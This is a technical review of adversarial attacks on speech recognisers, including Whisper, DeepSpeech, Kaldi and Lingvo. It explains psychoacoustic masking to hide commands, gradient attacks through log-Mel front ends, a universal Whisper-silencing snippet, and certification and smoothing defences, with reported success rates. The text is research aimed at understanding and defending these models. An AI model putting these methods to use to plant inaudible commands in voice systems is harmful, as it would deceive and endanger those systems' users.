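Two research groups exploited masking in 2019. One of them, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, used the hearing model from MP3 compression in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*. The model estimates how much energy an encoder can remove from each part of a recording without a noticeable loss, and they used these estimates to decide where to add energy. They shaped the perturbation with the gradient, scaling the gradient down wherever the perturbation approached or exceeded the hearing threshold.

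The attack targeted Kaldi, a widely used open-source recogniser, using an adapted front end that, as described, takes the logarithm of the squared magnitudes directly, with no Mel filters. This matters for the second premise because a plain logarithmic spectrogram, like log-Mel features, records energy and ignores masking, which lets an attacker hide a perturbation behind louder speech. A fair test of the premise would need to run the same masking attack on both kinds of input, or compare them with features that model masking.

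Keeping the perturbation inaudible made the attack harder. After 500 rounds of optimisation on speech recordings, WER against the attacker's text was 2.14% when the attack ignored the hearing thresholds, 36.43% when the perturbation could exceed them by about 20 dB, and 138.21% when it could not exceed them at all. With up to 5,000 rounds and target phrases short enough for the recording, at least 91 of 100 attempts succeeded in every setting. The highest success rate, 98 of 100, came with an allowance of 40 dB, so it does not apply to perturbations kept strictly below the thresholds.

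Schönherr and colleagues then asked 22 people to write down what they heard. Their WER was 12.59% on the original recordings and 12.61% on the attacked ones, and nobody could make out the hidden command. This test measures whether people understand the speech, which they may do even if they hear a hiss behind it. In a separate test of sound quality, 27 listeners compared versions directly and usually rated the original above the attacked recordings. They rated attacks that used the hearing thresholds above attacks that did not.

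Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a recogniser that takes filterbank features as input. They first found a perturbation with a small peak amplitude that made Lingvo output the chosen sentence. They then dropped the amplitude limit and penalised only the parts of the perturbation that rose above the masking threshold. The attack succeeded on all 1,000 recordings tested, so perturbations shaped to be inaudible passed through the filterbank.

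Eighty people recruited online took part in the audibility test, and three were excluded for failing control questions. For comparison, the test included an earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner that limits peak amplitude and ignores masking.

| Listeners' answers | Clean recording | Attack using masking | Earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single recording | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Judged it identical to the clean recording | 85% | 76% | 24% |
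| Chose the clean recording as more natural | – | 66% | 82% |

The drop from 66% to 23% is strong evidence that masking hides perturbations effectively. The remaining difference between 23% and 19% was not statistically significant. But when listeners could compare an attacked recording with the original, they picked the original 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. So the perturbation was hard to notice without a reference, but not strictly inaudible. This may be partly because Qin and colleagues calculated masking over frames of 2,048 samples, or 128 ms. A calculation over frames this long can treat a perturbation in a short pause as masked by the speech around it, even though a listener may still hear it.

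When Qin and colleagues simulated playing the attacked recordings in a room, the masked perturbations never produced the chosen sentence. They then optimised new perturbations for both masking and room echoes, which raised the success rate to about 50%, but listeners reported noise 83% of the time, compared with 6% for clean recordings in the same test.

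## How the logarithm enlarges changes in quiet parts

The third premise, that the logarithm enlarges changes in quiet cells, is correct. A perturbation that shifts a loud cell by less than a tenth of a decibel can shift a quiet one by 20 dB. Front ends set a minimum value for very quiet cells, but Whisper's minimum is too low to remove the effect of perturbations of the usual size. A better reason to doubt the argument is that the network's decision may depend very little on quiet cells.

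### The derivative of a cell

A log-Mel cell has the value y = log(E + c), where E is the energy that one Mel filter collects in one frame and c is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. We can find how y responds to a single waveform sample by following a small change ε in sample x(j) through the front end. The sample is at position n = j − 160m in frame m.

1. The STFT adds ε · w(n) · e^(−2πikn/400) to X(m, k).
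2. Squaring the magnitude changes the energy of bin k by about ε · 2w(n) · |X(m, k)| · cos(φ(k) + 2πkn/400), where φ(k) is the phase of X(m, k). This is the cross term again.
3. The Mel filter multiplies each of these changes by its weight M(k) and adds them up.
4. The logarithm divides the sum by E + c.

Together, the four steps give

∂y/∂x(j) = [2w(n) / (E + c)] · Σ M(k) · |X(m, k)| · cos(φ(k) + 2πkn/400), summed over k = 0, 1, …, 200.

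The logarithm contributes the factor 1/(E + c) to the derivative, but this factor alone overstates how much more sensitive quiet bands are. When c is negligible, sensitivity is inversely proportional to amplitude rather than energy. Suppose one band has a thousandth of another's amplitude. Its energy is a million times smaller, so the factor is a million times larger. But the magnitudes |X| in the sum are a thousand times smaller, so the derivative is only a thousand times larger.

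Once E falls below c, sensitivity starts to fall as the cell gets quieter. The denominator stops shrinking while the magnitudes continue to fall, so the derivative reaches zero in a completely silent cell. Cells with energy about equal to c are the most sensitive, and a smaller c makes them more sensitive.

### A loud cell and a quiet cell

Suppose one cell contains a steady tone with amplitude 1 and another contains a tone with amplitude 0.001. The attacker adds a tone with amplitude 0.01 to each, at the same frequency and in phase. If r is the ratio of the added amplitude to the original, the cell's level rises by 20 log₁₀(1 + r) decibels. For the loud cell, r is 0.01 and the level rises by 0.09 dB. For the quiet cell, r is 10 and the level rises by 20.8 dB, about 240 times as much.

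| Change with an amplitude of 0.01 | Loud cell | Quiet cell |
|---|---|---|
| One sample at the frame's centre, in phase | +0.0009 dB | +0.8 dB |
| Steady tone, in phase | +0.09 dB | +20.8 dB |
| Steady tone, opposite phase | −0.09 dB | +19.1 dB |

(The first row counts only the tone's main frequency bin.)

The last row shows that the attacker has less control over the quiet cell than its sensitivity suggests. Because the perturbation is ten times as large as the original tone, it raises the quiet cell by about 20 dB regardless of phase. To lower the cell, the attacker would need a much smaller perturbation that cancels the tone.

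The derivative is also a poor guide to changes this large. Linear extrapolation from it gives a rise of 87 dB in the quiet cell, more than four times the true figure. The logarithm flattens as the energy grows, so after the first jump, another tenfold increase in the perturbation adds only about 20 dB. This is one reason an attacker who uses gradients has to take small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

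### Pauses and high frequencies

Pauses are an obvious place to find quiet cells. Suppose the background of a recording is a faint hiss with a standard deviation of 0.0003, roughly consistent with the pause in Chen's example. FAKEBOB's perturbation had a standard deviation of about 0.00155 there. The energies of two unrelated noises add on average, so the perturbation raises the energy in every band nearly 28-fold, or by 14 dB. In a bin containing a speech component of amplitude 0.1, the same perturbation typically changes the value by less than 0.02 dB.

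The background hiss also limits the effect because, like the constant c, it adds to the value inside the logarithm. In a quieter room, the same perturbation would change the cell values more.

Some cells can also be quiet while someone is talking. In *Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition*, Nielsen and Tan (2022) compared the spectrum of a sentence before and after a white-box attack on the recogniser DeepSpeech. They note that speech has much less energy at high frequencies, so a perturbation there is more prominent relative to the speech. If the bins of a high band were 60 dB weaker than the component with an amplitude of 0.1, FAKEBOB's noise would raise that band by about 6.6 dB on average.

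Nielsen and Tan also trained separate detectors on pauses and on speech, using MFCCs, which include the logarithm. They scored the detectors by the probability of ranking a randomly chosen attacked segment above a clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. The score was 0.970 on pauses and 0.833 on speech, as we would expect from the third premise. But speech also varies more than background noise, which would make attacks harder to detect in speech regardless of the compression.

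### Why rescaling a filter changes almost nothing

One might try to reduce the problem by turning down the bands where perturbations stand out. Before the logarithm, this has almost no effect. Multiplying a filter by a constant g gives

log(gE + c) = log g + log(E + c/g).

The term log g is the same for every frame and for both clean and attacked recordings, so it cancels out of any difference between them. The only remaining effect of g is to replace c with c/g. Turning a filter down to a tenth therefore acts like raising its constant tenfold, which matters only in cells whose values are already close to that constant.

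Some software rescales whole filters. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes an option called "slaney", which divides each filter's weights by the filter's width. Whisper uses this normalisation. Its widest filter is about eight times as wide as its narrowest, so the division lowers the top band by 9 dB relative to the bottom one. This can change a perturbation's effect because Whisper's next steps compare all cells with a common limit rather than treating each band separately.

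### Where the floor lies

A copy of Whisper's preprocessing code on Hugging Face confirms the floor of 10⁻¹⁰ and the limit of 80 dB below the loudest cell. The code then adds 4 to the base-10 logarithm and divides the result by 4. Mintlify's *log mel spectrogram*, a documentation page for the same function, lists the same operations.

Dividing by 4 makes 40 dB one unit of the network's input, so the grid's full range of 80 dB is two units wide. The quiet cell's rise of 20.8 dB becomes 0.52, about a quarter of the range, and the loud cell's rise becomes 0.002.

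The 80 dB limit caps the effect. If the loudest cell has an amplitude of 1, the limit corresponds to an amplitude of 0.0001. A perturbation of 0.01 can then raise a cell by about 40 dB at most, however quiet the cell was. If a cell starts below the limit, the part of the rise below the limit is lost. If the perturbation leaves the cell below the limit, the cell's value in the network's input doesn't change.

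Suppose the strongest component of a recording has an amplitude of 0.1 and sits at the peak of a low-frequency filter. With Whisper's filters, the loudest cell has an energy of about 2.7, so the limit is 2.7 × 10⁻⁸. If the perturbation is white noise with standard deviation σ, it adds about 150σ² to each frequency bin. Each filter's weights add up to about 0.025, so the noise adds about 3.75σ² to each cell. In a silent passage, the noise stays under the limit on average if σ is below about 0.000085.

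FAKEBOB's noise is 18 times as strong and is 25 dB above the limit. In this example, a perturbation would have to be more than 58 dB quieter than the strongest component for the limit to hide it. The attacks by Shah and Raj and by Zhang and colleagues are much louder, with SNRs of 15 to 24 dB. The limit removes faint residues in very clean recordings but does not stop attacks of the usual strength.

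The fixed floor of 10⁻¹⁰ has even less effect, because the 80 dB limit lies above it unless the recording's strongest component has an amplitude below about 0.006. Other front ends set their own constants. PyTorch's *Source code for torchaudio.compliance.kaldi*, a module that computes features in the style of the Kaldi recogniser, defines one of about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. This is about a thousand times Whisper's, but a meaningful comparison also requires the scale of each waveform. If a program stores samples as integers up to 32,768 instead of fractions up to 1, its energies are about a billion times larger.

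A hard floor also makes it harder to search for an attack. Below the floor, a cell's value is constant, so its gradient is zero and a white-box attacker can't use it to choose a perturbation. This is more an inconvenience than an obstacle, because the attacker can restore the gradient by adding a random perturbation loud enough to lift the cell over the floor.

### Cube roots and adaptive normalisation

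The cube root, y = E^(1/3), is a common alternative to the logarithm for compressing the range between loud and quiet sounds, and it also roughly follows perceived loudness. The slope of the logarithm with respect to energy is 1/E, while that of the cube root is 1/(3E^(2/3)). With respect to amplitude, the logarithm becomes 1,000 times steeper as amplitude falls from 1 to 0.001, while the cube root becomes only 10 times steeper.

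The two features have different units, so their changes are easier to compare as shares of the difference between the loud and quiet cells. This difference is 60 dB for the logarithm and 0.99 for the cube root.

| Added tone with an amplitude of 0.01, in phase | Logarithm | Cube root |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the loud cell | 0.14% | 0.67% |
| Change in the quiet cell | 35% | 4% |

The cube root reduces the change in the quiet cell to about a ninth, but makes the change in the loud cell nearly five times as large. An attacker therefore loses some influence over pauses and gains some over vowels. We cannot determine from the slopes alone which matters more, so researchers have to attack trained recognisers to find out.

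Per-channel energy normalisation (PCEN), which Ahadzi and colleagues used in a learnable form, adapts to the recent loudness of each band. In its usual form,

y = (E / (ε + M)^α + δ)^r − δ^r,

where M is a running average of the band's energy and ε is a small constant. Common settings are α = 0.98, δ = 2 and r = 0.5. If we round α to 1, drop ε and hold M fixed, the slope is 1 / (2M · √(E/M + 2)). When E is far below M, this is close to 0.35/M. Unlike the logarithm's slope, it does not keep rising as the cell gets quieter.

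PCEN therefore gives good protection in a short gap after a loud sound, while M is still high. In the running example, the quiet cell changes by less than a hundredth as much as the loud one. In a long pause, M falls to the background level and the slope rises with 1/M. If M moves 2.5% of the way towards the current energy in each frame, a perturbation that starts in a long pause initially changes the quiet cell nearly 700 times as much as it would change a steady loud one, compared with 240 times for the logarithm. If the perturbation stays constant, the effect then fades as M adjusts to the new energy.

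### Worst-case bounds through the front end

The examples so far follow particular perturbations, while a verifier tries to prove that no perturbation within a budget can change the model's answer. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents a verifier called PROVER, which starts from the waveform and bounds how much perturbations within the budget can change the values through the transform, the Mel filters and the logarithm. It works on classifiers with LSTM layers, a type of recurrent network that processes frames in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones.

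PROVER first lets every sample vary independently within the budget. It then splits the front end into four stages: a matrix that combines pre-emphasis (a filter that strengthens high frequencies), windowing and the Fourier transform; squaring; a second matrix for the Mel filters; and the logarithm. The two matrix stages are linear, so PROVER handles them exactly and has to approximate only the squaring and the logarithm.

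For each of these curves, PROVER finds one straight line that never lies below it and one that never lies above it. For example, if x is between 1 and 3, its square is between 4x − 4 and 4x − 3. The upper line joins the ends of the curve, and the lower one touches it in the middle. The logarithm curves the other way, so its lower line joins the ends and its upper line touches the curve between them.

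Bounds of this kind are tighter than plain intervals because they preserve the relation between a value and its source. For example, take x² − 4x, where x lies between 1 and 3. An interval method bounds x² between 1 and 9 and 4x between 4 and 12, so it bounds the difference between −11 and 5, ignoring that both terms depend on the same x. The two lines bound x² between 4x − 4 and 4x − 3, so the 4x cancels and the difference lies between −4 and −3, which is the true range. The same thing happens throughout the grid, because neighbouring frames share samples and neighbouring Mel bands share frequency bins.

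Quiet cells make this task harder. If the perturbation budget allows a component's amplitude to vary by ±0.01, a component of 1 spans 0.17 dB after the logarithm, while a component of 0.02 spans 9.5 dB. The perturbation could cancel a component of 0.001 entirely, so without a floor its logarithm has no lower limit. Because the logarithm is undefined for negative energy, Ryou and colleagues use a flatter linear lower bound on the square where the ordinary one would go below zero.

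PROVER uses planes instead of lines to bound the products of two curved functions in the LSTM layers. It computes five candidate planes for each bound and adjusts their mixture by gradient descent to make the proof succeed. It certifies a recording if it can prove that the correct class scores higher than every other class under every allowed perturbation.

Ryou and colleagues measured the perturbation budget in decibels relative to the recording's largest sample. They tested two small classifiers, both with ten Mel filters, on recordings the classifiers got right. On Google Speech Commands, a dataset of single spoken words with 35 labels, PROVER certified 75% of recordings at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB. The classifier's ordinary accuracy was 80%.

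On a set of spoken digits, they measured how much the lines contribute by replacing them with intervals for both the square and the logarithm. (This test used a single plane per bound in the network.)

| Budget on spoken digits | Certified with lines | Certified with intervals |
|---|---|---|
| −90 dB | 86% | 61% |
| −80 dB | 70% | 20% |

The drop shows how much precision a crude treatment of the front end loses, though it doesn't separate the logarithm from the squaring.

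These budgets are extremely small. At −100 dB, no sample changes by more than a hundred-thousandth of the recording's peak. A 16-bit audio file stores amplitudes in steps of 1/32,768, so rounding the samples after adding such a perturbation would remove it. FAKEBOB's limit in Chen's example was about −43 dB relative to the nearby speech, which is more than 700 times as large in amplitude. PROVER's certificates are sound, but they don't cover attacks of that size. An uncertified recording is not necessarily vulnerable, because the bounds may be too loose to complete the proof.

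Later verifiers have mostly tightened the approximation of the recurrent network. In *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) choose the upper and lower planes together to keep the volume and surface area between them small, whereas PROVER optimises each plane separately. They report higher verification accuracy than earlier methods on image, speech and text tasks. This is progress on small classifiers, but a recogniser that can output any sentence is much harder to verify.

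Other methods apply the perturbation budget to the front end's output. Pal and Johnson (2023), in *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers*, perturb the extracted features, so they don't need to compute bounds through the logarithm. Randomised smoothing, which certifies a classifier's majority answer under added noise, can work on either the waveform or the features. But Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, stress that a guarantee about log-Mel features does not apply to the waveform.

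### Large feature changes and changed decisions

For small changes, the change in the network's score for a word is the sum of each cell's change multiplied by the score's sensitivity to that cell. The logarithm affects how much each cell changes, while training determines the sensitivity. In the two-tone example, the quiet cell changes about 240 times as much as the loud one, so the two would contribute equally if the score were 240 times as sensitive to the loud cell.

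A network trained on varied recordings should learn to ignore much of the variation in quiet cells, because background noise can make the cells in a pause differ by 20 dB between two recordings of the same sentence. But it can't ignore quiet cells altogether, because silence also carries information. A brief gap after the "s" helps distinguish "stay" from "say", so a perturbation that fills the gap might affect the network's output.

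Pal and Johnson show that large feature changes can leave a classifier's decision unchanged. One of their classifiers distinguishes white, pink and brown noise using two features. When both features could vary by up to 50% of the mean at every time step, the verifier proved that the classification would not change for 80% of test recordings. At 90% of the mean, the share fell to 8%. The task is far simpler than speech recognition, so only the general principle carries over.

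The meeting-room experiment by Zhang and colleagues is closer to a real attack. They also played Gaussian noise for comparison, which would have raised the quiet cells too, but it never got the impostor accepted. Raising quiet cells was therefore not enough in that experiment.

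## Attacking the waveform and attacking the features

The fourth premise, that an attacker can steer the features by changing the waveform, holds for white-box attacks on digital recordings. Every step of the front end has a derivative, so the attacker can calculate how each audio sample affects the network's output and adjust the samples accordingly, without first choosing a target log-Mel grid and searching for a sound that matches it. Changing the grid directly is simpler, but the altered grid may not match any sound.

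### Sending the gradient back to the samples

Attackers reuse the calculation that trains neural networks. They keep the network fixed and change the recording, the reverse of training, as The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* (2018) explains. Both training and attacks start from a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from a goal. The attacker works backwards from the loss through the network to the log-Mel grid to find, for each cell, the rate g(m, b) at which the loss changes with the value in band b of frame m.

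The attacker then goes through the front end in reverse.

1. Dividing g(m, b) by E + c, the cell's energy plus the floor constant, reverses the logarithm and gives the sensitivity of the loss to that energy.
2. Each frequency bin adds up the sensitivities of the Mel cells it feeds, weighted by the filters. Call this sum s(m, k).
3. Multiplying s(m, k) by 2X(m, k) accounts for the squared magnitude and brings back the phase of the speech.
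4. A reversed Fourier transform turns each frame back into samples, the window multiplies them again, and the overlapping frames add up.

This sums the derivative formula for a single cell over the whole grid. The result is a copy of the recording, filtered with a separate gain for each frame and frequency bin. The gain is positive where more energy would raise the loss and negative where less energy would. The gradient follows the phase of the speech, and it also accounts for the overlap between frames, because the last step combines the effects of all the frames that share a sample.

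One backward pass through the model gives a derivative for each of the 160,000 samples in a 10-second recording. An attacker who tested the samples one at a time would have to run the model 160,000 times.

Following the gradient also makes a perturbation much more effective than noise. For small changes, the loss changes by the sum of each sample's change multiplied by its derivative. For a given perturbation energy, this sum is largest when the perturbation is proportional to the gradient. A random perturbation with the same energy typically achieves only 1/√N of that, where N is the number of samples. A 10-second recording at 16 kHz has 160,000 samples, so noise would need 400 times the amplitude, or 52 dB more, to have the same effect.

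### The first targeted attacks on speech recognition

The Mel step was once an obstacle to generating adversarial audio. According to *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (2018), an earlier attack framework could not pass gradients through it, so it produced adversarial spectrograms but no audio. Another early attack, Houdini, could only make a recogniser output phrases that sounded similar to the original.

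Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, removed both limits. They attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a recurrent recogniser that took Mel-frequency features as input, and differentiated the whole system from the loss to the samples. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) condenses their method into one line:

minimise Loss(MFCC(x + v), l) + ε · ‖v‖,

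where x is the recording, v the perturbation, l the attacker's phrase, and ε the weight given to keeping v small.

DeepSpeech outputs letter probabilities for 50 frames per second, so it can spell "cat" in many ways, for example with the "a" held for ten frames or twelve. The loss, called connectionist temporal classification (CTC), adds up the probabilities of all these spellings and takes the negative logarithm. Carlini and Wagner lowered this loss in up to 5,000 small steps under a limit on the perturbation's peak. Whenever they found a perturbation that worked, they tightened the limit and continued until they couldn't find a quieter one.

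They targeted ten randomly chosen wrong phrases for each of 100 recordings and succeeded every time. They measured distortion as the peak of the perturbation relative to the peak of the recording, so −31 dB means the perturbation's peak is about 1/35 of the recording's.

| What the attacker made DeepSpeech output | Mean distortion |
|---|---|
| A chosen phrase, from speech | −31 dB |
| A chosen phrase, from classical music | −20 dB |
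| 50 chosen characters per second, from speech | −18 dB |
| Nothing, from speech | below −45 dB |

The third row bears on the fourth premise. Fifty characters per second is the most that DeepSpeech can output, so the attacker determined the letter in every frame. This required a perturbation only 13 dB louder than the ordinary attack, or about 4.5 times the amplitude, even though overlapping frames share samples and might be expected to prevent such control.

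Carlini and Wagner also found some evidence that the front end hinders attackers. A single large step along the gradient, which often fools image classifiers, never produced a chosen phrase. The loss fell at first and then levelled off. They attributed this to the non-linear MFCC computation and the many rounds of recurrent processing, but did not separate their effects. Taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient each time overcame the problem, so the front end would stop only simple attacks.

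Carlini and Wagner also attacked through MP3 compression, which has no useful derivative because it rounds values, and a rounded value either stays the same or jumps. They calculated the gradient as if the compression changed nothing. The individual gradient steps were probably wrong, but on average they pointed in a useful direction, and the resulting attacks survived compression, though with about 15 dB more distortion.

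But the basic attack's 100% success rate applies only to files that reach the recogniser unchanged. Random noise too weak to affect the transcription of ordinary recordings removed the attacker's phrase, and the attack also failed when the audio was played through a loudspeaker and recorded again.

### Gradient attacks on Whisper

Whisper is much more robust to ordinary noise than recognisers of DeepSpeech's generation, but this does not protect it from gradient attacks. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) attacked every size of Whisper available at the time with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method that repeatedly takes a step along the gradient and shrinks the perturbation if it exceeds the budget. They ran 200 steps on each of 75 audiobook recordings and compared the results with those from white noise as loud as the speech.

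| WER of multilingual Whisper | Clean | White noise, SNR 0 dB | PGD attack, SNR 40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% |
| Large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% |

In each row, the attack did slightly more damage than noise with 100 times its amplitude, a gap of about 40 dB. This is not far from the 52 dB calculated above, although that calculation strictly applies only to tiny changes.

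The same attack also gave the tiny model nearly three times the WER of the large one, although all three models take the same 80-band log-Mel input. More surprisingly, a recogniser of similar size to the small model, trained on far less data, had a much higher WER in white noise (89.1%) but about the same WER under attack (63.2%). Whisper's much larger training set evidently helped it cope with noise but gave it little protection against a perturbation designed for it.

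Targeted attacks were harder. Olivier and Raj tried to make each model transcribe 17 recordings as a fixed sentence containing a web address. They succeeded with 9 recordings on the small multilingual model and 14 on the large one. The first word was the hardest to force, so they doubled its weight in the loss.

An attacker can also compute a perturbation before the speech it targets exists. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) used gradients to train a silencing snippet like those Wong and Shen later studied. They trained it on many recordings. When placed before new recordings, it silenced the small multilingual model on 98.7% of them, while a random snippet had no effect. The snippet avoids the phase problem that weakens a perturbation played over unknown speech, because nearly all of its frames contain no speech.

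### Changing the grid directly

Some researchers skip the front end and add the perturbation directly to the features. The attacker then only needs g(m, b), the gradient at the grid, and can change each cell independently. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Neural Architectures for Audio Event Detection*, attacked four networks this way. The networks recognise 527 kinds of sound, such as sirens and hammering, in 10-second clips, and all four took the same 64-band log-Mel grid as input. In one attack, no cell could change by more than 0.1.

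Li and colleagues measured performance with mean average precision, which is 1 if a network ranks every correct clip above every wrong one. They also added Gaussian noise with a nominal size of 0.1, once to the grid and once to the waveform.

| Network | Clean | Attack on the grid | Noise on the grid | Noise on the waveform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (AST) | 0.411 | 0.260 | 0.248 | 0.191 |
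| Convolutional and transformer | 0.411 | 0.164 | 0.056 | 0.155 |
| Convolutional and recurrent | 0.406 | 0.082 | 0.049 | 0.158 |
| Convolutional (ResNet) | 0.382 | 0.011 | 0.165 | 0.147 |

Under the attack, the ResNet lost nearly all of its performance, while the transformer kept more than 60% of its score. The features and the attack budget were the same for both, so the difference must come from the networks or from how well the attack worked on each.

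The attack may be flawed. It is supposed to find the worst case, but three of the four networks did worse under random noise on the grid. This may be because 0.1 was the variance of the noise, which would make its standard deviation about 0.32 and the noise at least three times as strong as the attack. Otherwise, the attack missed much more damaging grids. Li and colleagues also describe the attack inconsistently, as both a single step and 20 steps. The table shows that the network matters, but I would not trust its exact ranking.

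The two noise columns show that a perturbation budget means little unless you specify the space it applies to. With noise on the grid, the ResNet did second best and the convolutional-recurrent network did worst. With noise of the same nominal size on the waveform, the two networks swapped ranks.

In feature space, the size of a 0.1 perturbation in decibels depends on how the features are scaled. It is 0.43 dB if the cells are natural logarithms, 1 dB if they are base-10 logarithms, and 4 dB on Whisper's rescaled grid.

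A waveform attack can change the features by far more than limits like these allow. In the earlier example of a pause with a faint hiss, FAKEBOB's noise never exceeded 0.002 in any sample, but it multiplied the energy of every band by 28. This raised the natural logarithm of each band's energy by 3.3, which is 33 times a limit of 0.1. A network that resists every change to the grid within such a limit could therefore still fail against a quiet waveform attack. Conversely, a successful attack on the grid doesn't prove that there is a sound with the same effect.

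### Turning an altered grid back into sound

Some altered grids don't match any sound. With the common Mel formula, for example, the two lowest cells keep a fixed energy ratio, so no recording can produce a grid in which an attacker has changed only one of them. The complex STFT also has consistency conditions.

To turn an altered grid into sound, the attacker has to guess how each band's energy divides among its frequency bins, and then guess the phases. The Griffin-Lim algorithm is a common way to estimate the phases. It combines the desired magnitudes with arbitrary phases, converts them into sound, and analyses that sound again. It then keeps the new phases, restores the desired magnitudes, and repeats. The final sound usually matches the grid only approximately, and the errors can be larger than the perturbation.

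Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether an attack on a spectrogram survives conversion into sound. They trained two networks to sort music into ten genres, one using spectrograms and the other using waveforms. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. They altered spectrograms to fool the spectrogram network, then rebuilt the audio from them and gave it to the waveform network.

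| Network and input | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram network, Mel | 81.87% | 12.09% |
| Spectrogram network, plain STFT | 75.84% | 11.58% |
| Waveform network, rebuilt audio | 78.29% | 27.91% |

For the last row, Koerich and colleagues rebuilt the audio from altered STFT spectrograms rather than Mel spectrograms. They reused the phases of the original recordings, so they didn't have to estimate them. They did not test audio rebuilt from Mel spectrograms because Griffin-Lim made even unaltered music very noisy, with an SNR of 8.7 dB. This supports the view that an attacker who starts from the Mel grid has trouble recovering a clean waveform.

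The drop to 27.91% shows that the altered audio also confused a network that was not used in the attack. Noise alone may explain part of the drop, because the SNR was only 14.6 dB. A second attack, which used repeated small steps, fooled the spectrogram network more thoroughly with a quieter perturbation (an SNR of 20.2 dB), and the waveform network's accuracy was 33.35%. A test with random noise at the same levels would show how much of the drop came from the design of the perturbation. Four listeners noticed a difference in every pair of original and attacked recordings, although most described it as slight background noise.

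The first two rows are no evidence that Mel filters made the attack easier, since both networks ended up performing close to chance. The waveform network is also a poor example of a model without a front end, because its first layer was a fixed set of gammatone filters, which imitate the frequency bands of the inner ear.

### What a certificate covers

The choice of space matters even more for guarantees. Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of an input, each with different Gaussian noise, and returns the most common answer. If noise with standard deviation σ leaves the winning class with a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, no perturbation smaller than

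R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. Size means the square root of the sum of all squared changes.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the winning class from the others. If the input lies at distance d from the boundary, each noisy copy stays on the correct side with probability Φ(d/σ). Setting this probability equal to p and solving for d gives the formula. With σ = 0.02 and p = 0.99, for example, R is about 0.047.

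The guarantee holds only in the space that received the noise, so a waveform certificate covers a ball of waveforms around the recording, while a log-Mel certificate covers a ball of grids. Reversing the sign of every sample leaves the log-Mel grid unchanged, so the new recording is at the centre of the log-Mel ball. In waveform space, its distance from the original is twice the original's norm. Adding a faint hiss to a pause changes the waveform slightly but the grid a lot.

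Dividing a feature certificate's radius by the steepest possible slope of the front end converts it to a waveform certificate, but the logarithm makes that slope so large that the result is nearly useless. If a cell's energy were the square of an amplitude A, its value would be log(A² + c), and the steepest slope would be 1/√c. With c set to Whisper's floor of 10⁻¹⁰, this slope is 100,000, so the waveform radius would be at most a hundred-thousandth of the feature radius.

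Park and colleagues compared the two kinds of certificate on the same log-Mel classifiers, with σ = 0.02 in each space. They measured the share of recordings that the smoothed classifier labeled correctly with a certified radius above zero. On the environmental sounds in ESC-50, this share was 68.42% with noise on the features and 65.53% with noise on the waveform. On spoken keywords, the waveform result was slightly higher, at 92.10% against 91.59% for features. The ESC-50 gap is smaller than the reported spread of the waveform result (±2.95 points). Even a clear gap would not mean that the features are more robust, because σ = 0.02 is a different amount of noise in each space.

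The waveform certificates are also very small, with a median radius of 0.064 on both datasets at σ = 0.02. Park and colleagues drew 10,000 noisy copies of each recording and allowed an error probability of 0.001. Even if all 10,000 copies give the same answer, this procedure can only establish that p is at least 0.9993, which limits R to 3.2σ, or 0.064. At least half of the radii therefore reached the maximum that the sample count allowed.

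For a one-second keyword, that radius corresponds to an SNR of 66 dB. Olivier and Raj's attack, at 40 dB, used perturbations with 20 times that relative amplitude, far outside such a guarantee.

Any processing of the sound after the noise is added becomes part of the classifier being certified. When Park and colleagues clipped each noisy sample to the range from −1 to 1, certified accuracy at σ = 0.0025 fell from 92.25% to 80.05% on keywords and from 68.70% to 53.70% on ESC-50. The certificates remained valid for the classifier with clipping included.

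Most of this damage probably came from clipping the clean sound rather than from the noise. The reported SNRs imply that Park and colleagues scaled each recording to an average (root-mean-square) amplitude of 1, so clipping to the range −1 to 1 cut off many peaks. On keywords, the combined change from noise and clipping was 272 times as large as the noise alone, or about 68% of the sound's amplitude. Clipping would do much less harm to recordings that already fit within that range.

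Smoothing can still help against attacks that are too strong for its guarantee. Olivier and Raj smoothed Whisper's base model with σ = 0.02 and reduced its WER under the 40 dB attack from 80.4% to 21.4%, but WER on clean speech rose from 3.4% to 9.6%. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021), they found that targeted attacks on DeepSpeech2 needed an SNR of 5 to 14 dB with smoothing, versus 27 dB without it. They could hear the perturbations clearly at the stronger smoothing level.

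### Adversarial training and attacks through learned features

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of whether the front end makes these attacks inevitable. It compares the ordinary Whisper-small model with versions that went through adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked recordings paired with the correct transcripts. All versions keep a log-Mel front end, so if the front end made the attacks inevitable, retraining the network behind it should not help much.

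They also introduced an attack that alters a different set of features. A pretrained speech model converts the recording into learned features that describe its sounds, the attacker changes these features, and a vocoder (a network that generates audio) turns them back into a waveform. Whisper then computes its log-Mel grid from that waveform as usual.

| WER on English audiobooks | Ordinary Whisper-small | After adversarial training |
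|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4.75% | 5.72% |
| PGD on the waveform | 61.06% | 8.69% |
| VMI-FGSM on the waveform, designed to transfer between models | 78.84% | 30.29% |
| Attack through learned features | 75.43% | 71.26% |

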